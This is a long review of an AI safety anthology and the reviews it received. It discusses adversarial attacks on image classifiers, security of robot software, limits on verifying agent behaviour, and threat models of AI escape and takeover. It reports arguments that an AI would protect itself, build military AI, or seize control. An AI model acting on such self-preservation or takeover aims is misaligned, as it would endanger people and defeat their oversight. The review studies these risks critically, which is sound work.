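The camera always pointed roughly straight at the page, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the prints seem to work only in such limited settings. But *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes altered road signs that fooled recognition systems at high rates in drive-by tests, although some researchers had argued that self-driving cars were safe because a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a repeat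 of the printing experiment with an attack that accounts for how the classifier responds to the photographs. The attacks had improved, and accuracy fell to zero in many cases, but the sample was only six images and distortion from printing was still the main obstacle.

Kurakin and colleagues assumed in their main experiment that the attacker knows everything about the classifier. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Xiao, Iqbal and colleagues (2018) sort attacks by how much the attacker knows, and argue that keeping a model secret doesn't protect it for long. An attacker who can only send inputs and read the answers can train a substitute model on those answers, find adversarial examples for the substitute, and use them on the original. This often works because examples that fool one model tend to fool others. Kurakin and colleagues also found that a phone app using a different model mislabeled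 some of their prints, though they didn't measure how often.

### Securing the Robot Operating System

The Robot Operating System (ROS), the most popular software of its kind in research, is, despite its name, a layer of software through which a robot's programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Portugal, Santos and colleagues (2021) explain in *Bezpieczeństwo aplikacji robotów z wykorzystaniem ROS*, a Polish version of their chapter, that ROS had no security by default. Nodes sent messages in plain text and did not check who was at the other end. Anyone on the same network could watch the robot's video or shut down a node. A new node also replaced any existing node with the same name, so an attacker could substitute a false navigation node and send the robot the wrong way.

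Portugal and colleagues tested five protections on a desktop computer. They sent a 27-byte text message 600,000 times and a 343-kilobyte floor map 150,000 times, and repeated this at several speeds. Most of the protections hardly slowed the text messages, but the maps were much harder to handle.

| Software | Most maps per second | Average delay | What an intruder on the network could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
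| ROS without protection | 7,500, the highest rate tried | Under 0.4 milliseconds | Everything |
| Secure ROS | 7,500 | Shortest of the five protections | List nodes and services |
| ROS-AES encryption | 186 | 5.5 to 5.8 milliseconds | List nodes and shut them down |
| SROS | About 80 | 16 milliseconds | Nothing they tried |
| Secure-ROS-transport | About 80 | 16 milliseconds | List nodes and shut them down |
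| Rosauth | 1.6 | 125 seconds | Everything |

SROS and Secure-ROS-transport also lost about half the maps. Rosauth checks only outside programs that connect to ROS, such as web pages. Its backlog grew until maps arrived more than four minutes late.

Portugal and colleagues favor Secure ROS for its speed and SROS for its security. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to SROS, because they ran it with nodes written in Python but ran ROS with nodes written in C++, a faster language. It may also make Secure ROS look better than it is, because Secure ROS controls access between computers, and they ran the sender and receiver on the same one. The Bayesian Investor reviewer complains that the chapter focuses more on the loss of performance than on how secure the result is, and guesses that it addresses only routine risks. That seems right, but those risks include injuries, which a robot can cause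 without being intelligent.

Scott (2024), in *Upcoming ROS 1 End of Life*, announced that security updates for ROS 1 would stop on 31 May 2025 and reported that its successor, ROS 2, accounted for almost 80 percent of downloads. Open Robotics (2025), which maintains ROS, released the last ROS 1 package updates two days before the deadline. Robots that still run ROS 1 have little other protection because, according to *Securing Swarms* (2025), nobody developed or maintained its security add-ons well enough.

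ROS 2 comes with tools for encryption, access control and checking identities. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, reports that the setup is so burdensome that teams often skip it, and that researchers showed in 2025 how a tampered copy of the tools could steal a robot's secret keys. Encryption also protects a message only while it travels. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that encryption can't establish that the data match the robot's surroundings. ROS 2 could encrypt a picture of one of Kurakin's printouts, confirm which camera sent it, and deliver it intact, and the classifier could still misidentify it.

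### What nobody can check in general

Engineers could fix many of these weaknesses with enough effort, but Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent will always obey a set of rules. He models an agent as a program that repeatedly takes in an input and chooses an action based on everything that has happened so far. The rules divide all possible histories into good and bad ones. They must forbid something and always leave the agent at least one permitted action.

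He derives this from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs can determine about other programs. Suppose the only rule is that a robot must never press a red button. For any computer program, someone could build a robot that, on its nth turn, runs the first n steps of the program, then presses the button if the program has finished and waits if it hasn't. This robot breaks the rule if and only if the program eventually halts. A procedure that could check every robot could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

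Jilk accepts that engineers don't have to check every possible robot. They can refuse to build this one and choose a design simple enough to verify. He mentions that an agent that never does anything is easy to prove safe. But he worries about the amount of work, because engineers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for a system that learns, the proof would have to cover everything it might ever experience.

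An easier option is what he calls a deontological governor, a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes a permitted one if necessary. The engineers would have to verify only the governor, which stays the same while the agent learns. But if the agent tries to build a successor, the governor has to determine whether another program will always obey the rules, which is the original problem. Requiring every successor to have the same governor might get around this, but it would restrict what kinds of successor are possible.

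Jilk also has a more practical objection, which doesn't depend on the theorem. Rules apply to actions, but people care about results, and predicting results takes a model of physics and human behavior that nobody has. A rule against killing humans would need a list of ways to kill, which will always be incomplete, and a rule against causing death would need a definition of "cause". So Jilk wants researchers to stop talking about guarantees. He agrees with Yampolskiy that perfect safety is out of reach, but he thinks that measuring everything against it distracts people from the risks they can control. That seems the better conclusion, since the theorem doesn't show how likely any particular agent is to misbehave.

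### One chain or many routes

In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala argues that things could go wrong in many different ways, and that any one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a reply to skeptics, who often say that the risk must be small because the usual story has so many steps: someone builds an AGI, it becomes superintelligent, it escapes, and it takes over the world.

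As an invented example, if a disaster needs five steps, and each has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. If there are five independent routes to disaster with a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one leads there is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. People still disagree about which model is right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, contrasts a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, in which six conditions must all hold, with a 2022 essay by Soares, in which any one of several would be enough.

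Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, finds routes to catastrophe by varying each part of the usual story. Enough skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people might make an AI dangerous, even if it isn't better than people at everything. He counts anything that does serious damage worldwide and kills ten million people as a catastrophe, so the AI wouldn't have to take over the world. It might not need to escape either, because its owners could release it to make money, or keep it as an adviser whose advice has always been right, so that nobody risks their job by ignoring it. In another scenario, several AIs each calculate that a stronger one may act first. Some then attack early with little hope of success, because their chances would be even worse later.

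The 41 percent figure is right only if the routes are independent, which is doubtful because they share causes. Most routes become safer if researchers learn how to give AIs the right values, and more dangerous if competition makes developers careless. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that researchers succeed and no route leads to disaster, and that otherwise each route has a 20 percent chance of leading to one. Each route still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to 34 percent. If the five disasters always happened together or not at all, the chance would be 10 percent.

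Each route also requires several steps, since someone has to release the adviser or follow its advice, the adviser has to have bad aims, and everyone has to fail to stop it in time. Listing more routes raises the total risk only if each is reasonably likely, and Sotala doesn't show how likely they are. The Bayesian Investor reviewer expects the chapter to make uncertain people more uncertain, but not to affect the beliefs that make others confident that AI will be safe. Still, Sotala has a good answer to anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one route and treats the result as the total risk.

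### Lone destroyers and rival states

Torres worries more about people than about machines, and thinks technologies such as engineered pathogens will eventually let a single person wipe out humanity. Torres presents evidence that some people would want to do so, then asks how small the chance of any one of them getting such a weapon must be for humanity to survive.

Here too the result depends on whether the chances are independent. Suppose that 1,000 people would destroy the world if they could, and that each has a 1 percent chance of getting the means. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. But if everything depends on whether a workable design ever becomes available, all of them may get the means or none may, and the probability could be as low as 1 percent. The Bayesian Investor reviewer objects that Torres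 calculates as if the chances were independent, and so appears to overstate the danger drastically. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, because everyone's chance is high if a workable design is likely to become available.

Torres's remedy is a friendly superintelligence that governs the world and watches everyone closely enough to stop them. Andro Pavuna (2019), in a review for the Croatian journal *Međunarodne studije*, observes that most of the rest of the book contradicts the idea of a friendly superintelligence. The Bayesian Investor reviewer adds that a world ruler can create extinction risks of its own, and doubts that a real one would be as wise and stable as Torres imagines.

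Tinnirello thinks the greatest danger comes from states. He starts from offensive realism, the international relations theory that states compete for power because no world government protects them from each other. When one state develops military AI to feel safer, its rivals feel threatened and do the same, regardless of the treaties they have signed or what scientists advise. Much of this argument would apply to any powerful new weapon.

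If Tinnirello is right, Torres's plan faces a problem before anyone builds the superintelligence. Some state or company would have to build it, and every rival would see the project as an attempt to rule the world. Rivals might attack it, or rush to finish their own with less attention to safety. Torres could answer that this rivalry is why the world needs a single authority. But the plan still needs a way to establish that authority, and governments that can't trust a treaty are unlikely to trust a superintelligence built by someone else.

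Turchin and Denkenberger extend the arms race argument. Omohundro argued that an AI would protect itself, and they list the threats it might need protection from, including other AI developers, national governments, rival AIs and alien civilizations. They conclude that a self-improving AI would have reason to develop military AI, and they regret that researchers avoid the subject because it sounds like *The Terminator*. An AI with good values might face the same enemies, so good values would not be enough to prevent conflict. The Bayesian Investor reviewer finds the basic ideas useful but the writing sloppy, citing a claim that people typically assume the first superintelligence will be "infinitely stronger" than its rivals.

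Bostrom's chapter on openness is about how much of their research developers should publish, a choice they can make now. He expects openness to speed up progress in the short and medium term, because everyone can build on everyone else's work. Near the end of the race to build advanced AI, openness becomes dangerous because it tends to keep competing groups almost level, so any group that pauses for safety risks falling behind. Publishing a new algorithm helps small groups if the algorithm is all they need, but rich laboratories keep their lead if hardware is the bottleneck. Openness about safety research is easier to defend, since outsiders need to know something about a system to help make it safer. Developers could therefore share their safety methods while keeping some advances in capability to themselves, although the same result may contribute to both.

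### Machine-made propaganda

Chessen's chapter is about a nearer danger, which he calls MADCOM, for "machine-driven communications". He expected propagandists to use AI to produce messages on a scale that people could not match without machines of their own. Häggström found the chapter the most strikingly urgent of the reprints that were new to him. Pavuna considers the election manipulation of recent years trivial compared with what AI will allow. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thinks disinformation by itself is far from an extinction risk, but worries that it could make governments short-sighted just when they have to deal with more permanent dangers.

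The reviewer is more critical of Chessen's remedies, which include privacy laws and a call for Americans to pay for news again. Advertising funded American television news in the 1960s, and the reviewer thinks that news was about as responsible as any people could hope to return to. He instead blames sensational news on competition, because hundreds of websites now seek the attention that a few channels and newspapers used to share.

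In 2017 Chessen predicted that within ten years people would be unable to tell whether they were dealing with a human online. That has largely come true a year early, at least for text, since language models can now write messages that pass for a person's. He also predicted that machines talking to machines would eventually produce most online speech. The MIT AI Risk Repository's figures on deliberate harm and generated media are broadly consistent with that trend, but they count reported incidents and don't measure how much online speech machines produce. A fake video seen by ten million people may count as one incident, while a million automated comments may not be counted at all.

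## The book's place in the literature and its reviews

The publisher advertises the anthology as the first edited volume on building safe and secure advanced machine intelligence. In the description listed under Yampolskiy on WorldCat, the publisher also says that no similar book focuses on the technical side from a computer scientist's point of view, and that competing books are philosophical and meant for general readers.

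Two earlier volumes count against the anthology's claim to be first. The same publisher had already brought out *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016), a collection of papers from a conference on AI risk with some additions. The publisher also billed it as "the first volume of collected chapters dedicated to examining the risks of AI." Yampolskiy wrote its chapter on keeping an agent's utility function secure, and Omohundro and Sotala also contributed. Ben Goertzel's chapter is surely about constructing safe systems as well as examining risks, since it proposes an architecture that would let an AI rewrite itself radically and still keep its goals. The second volume, *The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller and colleagues, 2017), had Yampolskiy among its four editors. It opens with a part on risks and responses, and he and Sotala wrote both of its chapters.

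The remark about general readers is also odd, since the anthology includes Joy's magazine essay, part of a popular book by Kurzweil, and Frenkel's memoir.

The anthology's range does seem new. It covers printed adversarial images and robot software as well as superintelligence, whereas no chapter title in Müller's collection mentions an attack on an existing system. Unlike the anthology, Müller's collection has a chapter by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on what became of famous predictions about AI, and one by Anders Sandberg on the ethics of emulating brains. Its last chapter, by Mark Bishop, is subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI", while the anthology ends with Warwick's "Smart Machines ARE a Threat to Humanity".

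### A research agenda and a survey

The anthology also competed with shorter works. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems. They asked, for example, how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when doing so lets it clean faster. The other problems they described were systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision that is impractical to give often, dangerous experiments during learning, and situations unlike the training data. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite the paper as evidence that top researchers had accepted the name "AI safety". A machine-learning researcher could start work on any of these problems with existing systems, which isn't true of most of the problems in the anthology.

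*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compares the research agendas of several organizations and identifies seven groups of recurring problems. It credits an earlier survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy and names Sotala among those who commented on a draft. Comparing the anthology's chapters with the seven groups shows which problems the book covers only lightly.

| Problem | What researchers want | Main chapters in the anthology |
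| --- | --- | --- |
| Value specification | An AGI that works toward the right goals | Soares; Tegmark; Loreggia and colleagues; Prasad |
| Reliability | An agent that keeps the goals it started with | Omohundro; Herd and colleagues |
| Corrigibility | An agent that helps people correct their mistakes in designing it | Part of Soares |
| Security | Systems that withstand adversaries | Kurakin and colleagues; Kuznetsov, Edmunds, Xiao and colleagues; Portugal and colleagues |
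| Safe learning | No fatal mistakes while the system learns | None |
| Intelligibility | Decisions that people can understand | None |
| Societal consequences | Preparation for legal, economic, political and military effects | Chessen; Bostrom; Tinnirello; Torres; Turchin and Denkenberger |

The anthology is strongest in the last row, societal consequences. According to Everitt and colleagues, only one of the agendas they compared was broad enough to include them. But the two empty rows are serious gaps for a book meant to concentrate on technical aspects, and one of them, safe learning, was already prominent in *Concrete Problems*.

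A survey can also present an idea alongside objections to it, as Everitt and colleagues do with Drexler's proposal. They report his view, from private correspondence in 2017, that an AGI doesn't have to be an agent with a goal. AI tools could automate more and more of AI research and become superhumanly capable without containing any agent. They then give the objections that competing organizations would be tempted to give their tools more general abilities, and that a system of tools might act like an agent even if none of its parts did. This discussion takes two paragraphs and would be hard to reconstruct from Drexler's chapter alone. The survey doesn't have room for Portugal's measurements or Jilk's proof, but it is a guide to further reading, and several of the works worth reading are in the anthology.

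### What the reviewers thought

The publisher's page for the book quotes five endorsements, three of them from people connected to the book or its editor. Häggström wrote a chapter, Jacek Zurada is a colleague of Yampolskiy's at Louisville, and Danaylov interviewed Yampolskiy on a podcast. The other two come from the journal *International Affairs* and from Beidler, who calls the book a "comprehensive look at an emerging field" and thinks it suits specialists best.

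Häggström acknowledges his "vested interest" on his blog. He hadn't read every chapter in detail, and he concedes that the quality is uneven, but he predicts that the book will quickly become "essential reading". For a more systematic account, he recommends Michaël Trazzi's LessWrong review, which is based on reading all 28 chapters. Trazzi isn't fully independent either, since he and Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper that year about deliberately limiting an AI's abilities. Trazzi liked Part I, where he saw the later authors citing the earlier ones. He was less sure about Part II and complained that Frenkel, Prasad and Walker hardly addressed AI safety.

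The harshest review is by Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog. He ranked the papers by how much they might help with the largest risks from AI and skipped some he considered less important. McCluskey saw a modest cluster of authors who agree with Bostrom enough to share a paradigm, but he thought half the papers agreed on their topic about as much as medieval peasants would on airplane safety. He also saw few signs that many of the authors knew what the others had written, let alone that the section called "Responses of Scholars" responded to anything.

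In the publisher's excerpt, the *International Affairs* reviewer reaches the opposite verdict, calling the contributions "well integrated" and saying that "the chapters speak to each other". But the reviewer also describes the 28 chapters as organized under three themes, "security, artificial intelligence and safety". The book has two parts, and the three themes are just the words of its title, so the review is weak evidence of how well the chapters fit together.

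The publisher could answer McCluskey that it promised self-contained chapters, which people can read in any order or skip. That is a fair defense of the format, which is convenient for someone who only wants to know about robot software. But it doesn't justify calling the chapters responses in the heading if they don't respond to anything.

McCluskey guessed that the chapters mostly follow the order in which they were written. This is true of Part I, but Part II is in alphabetical order by first author. Tinnirello's chapter, which explains why states can't trust each other, comes directly before Torres's, which argues for a superintelligence to govern all states, only because of this alphabetical order.

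Still, he probably overstates how isolated the authors were. Kurzweil's chapter is a reply to Joy. Trazzi found that Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer Kurzweil and cite Omohundro, and that Herd and colleagues partly repeat Omohundro and Soares. Häggström mentions that Miller, Sotala and Torres discussed their chapters in detail at a research program he organized with Sandberg in Gothenburg in autumn 2017. So at least four of the Part II authors knew something of each other's work. But the book lacks an editor's commentary that tells readers where the chapters disagree.

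McCluskey asks why Prasad's and Portugal's chapters belong in the book. Pavuna, whose doctoral thesis was about mass data collection and democracy, considers this kind of variety the book's main achievement. He thinks Yampolskiy was bold to include so many social scientists and humanists, because engineers dominate AI development, which he thinks will have to change once autonomous machines are part of society. He admits that the book doesn't make clear which disciplines the field should include.

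These two judgments are compatible, because McCluskey was asking which papers reduce the largest risks and Pavuna was asking who should take part in the discussion. Prasad's chapter can do little to reduce those risks and still be a good reason to include political scientists.

Pavuna also calls the book a first, in his case the first multi-author work on AI safety that mainly aims to bring the subject to the general public. This is nearly the opposite of what the publisher told libraries, and it is hard to reconcile with Beidler's advice that the book is for specialists. Pavuna finds that parts of the book border on science fiction and that very few authors discuss how close superintelligence is. The dates they give range from 2020 to several centuries away. The survey by Everitt and colleagues is more useful on this point because it collects three polls in which the median date for human-level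 or superhuman AI fell between 2040 and 2061, depending on whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

### After the anthology

Häggström's prediction is difficult to test because the book's influence is hard to separate from that of its contents. Eleven chapters had already been published, and most of them were online. Someone who uses Omohundro's argument after first reading it in Yampolskiy's book will normally still cite the 2008 paper, which McCluskey was already calling a classic. The seventeen new chapters would provide a clearer test of the prediction.

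By December 2018, McCluskey thought a new paper by Bostrom had improved on the argument about lone destroyers in Torres's chapter. McCluskey had also seen unpublished writings in which Drexler explained his approach much more clearly than in his chapter, and urged Drexler to hurry up and publish. Drexler did so the next month in a long report, *Reframing Superintelligence*.

Yampolskiy used the book's title again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which refers to a subfield "commonly known as AI Safety and Security".

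Soares and Yudkowsky, who both have chapters in Part I, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. As the title suggests, Soares had become much more pessimistic since writing his anthology chapter, which treats value learning as an unsolved research problem with promising lines of attack. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he argued that AIs would end up with objectives nobody intended, that transforming the world would serve most objectives better, and that people could not survive most transformations. He asked listeners to imagine AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves and build their own infrastructure, and he thought humanity would most likely not survive them.

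He expects unintended objectives because "you don't get what you train for", as he put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors' taste for food kept them healthy, so an observer at the time might have thought evolution had produced creatures that wanted what was good for them. Once their descendants had the means, they made tasty food that harms them. His chapter presented this gap between labels and values as a problem for researchers to solve first, but he now treats it as the likely outcome.

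### Yampolskiy and the ban

Yampolskiy thought in 2016 that nobody could guarantee a safe superintelligence. He and Spellchecker also saw no "conceivable way" to make a policy of never building AGI succeed, because hardware was getting cheaper and sooner or later a small team could build one, perhaps in a garage. They thought it neither practical nor desirable to force everyone to live with technological limits like those of the Amish. They did think narrow AI could provide most of the benefits, and they hoped that researchers who understood the danger might hold back, as researchers had, at least for a time, with biological weapons and human cloning.

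By 2020 Yampolskiy was trying to support the pessimism more rigorously. He quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two meanings of "impossible": a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and "I can't see any way to do that." He says he aims for the first, and he concludes that the control problem is "not solvable". He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. People once claimed that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, and Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that such a claim covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

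In 2024, on Lex Fridman's podcast, Yampolskiy put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9 percent. Taken literally, this means a ban on superintelligence would have almost no chance of succeeding. If a ban had even a 10 percent chance of preventing superintelligence for the whole century, the risk from superintelligence could be at most 90 percent.

He has since explained the number differently. When the host of The Great Simplification (2026) asked in September whether he had revised his 99 percent, he replied that it "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence." He compared it to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, where nobody would argue about the decimals. The figure therefore concerns what happens if people build a superintelligence, not how likely they are to build one. The change from 99.9 to 99 is not evidence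 of growing optimism.

His view of a ban has changed. In an April interview transcribed by Singju Post (2026), he said that the United States and China "could and should" agree not to develop superintelligence. He thought China would stop if America signaled that it was not entering an arms race. By September he was asking for more: "A pause is not enough. It has to be a permanent ban." On The Great Simplification he also listed some encouraging signs, including a pause of a couple of weeks in frontier work at two laboratories and a letter in which about 1,200 employees asked the government to help them slow down.

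Part of the change may come from who can build such systems. In 2016 he worried about people building them in garages. Now he says that only the United States and China can train the most advanced models, which reduces the problem to two governments and a few companies. But he called the ban permanent, and in the same interview he agreed that the cost of using AI is collapsing. If training gets cheaper too, the ban would also have to stop people working in garages.

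The rest of his argument is much the same. He still wants narrow tools, such as systems that predict how proteins fold, and says that a safety mechanism for superintelligence must never make a mistake. He also still compares AI to people, whom nobody has managed to make safe. On The Great Simplification, he added that humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them. This explains why unsafe people haven't ended the world, and why he thinks a superintelligence would be different.

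Yampolskiy's older "Fundamental Theorem of Security" holds that every security system eventually fails. The ban he now favors is a security system, so by his own rule it will fail too, and he thinks a single violation could be the last. He could reply that a ban that lasts fifty years is still worth having. That is a good reply, but it also applies to the safety research he dismisses for offering only partial protection. Since neither can be perfect, he can justify preferring the ban only by showing that it would reduce the risk more.
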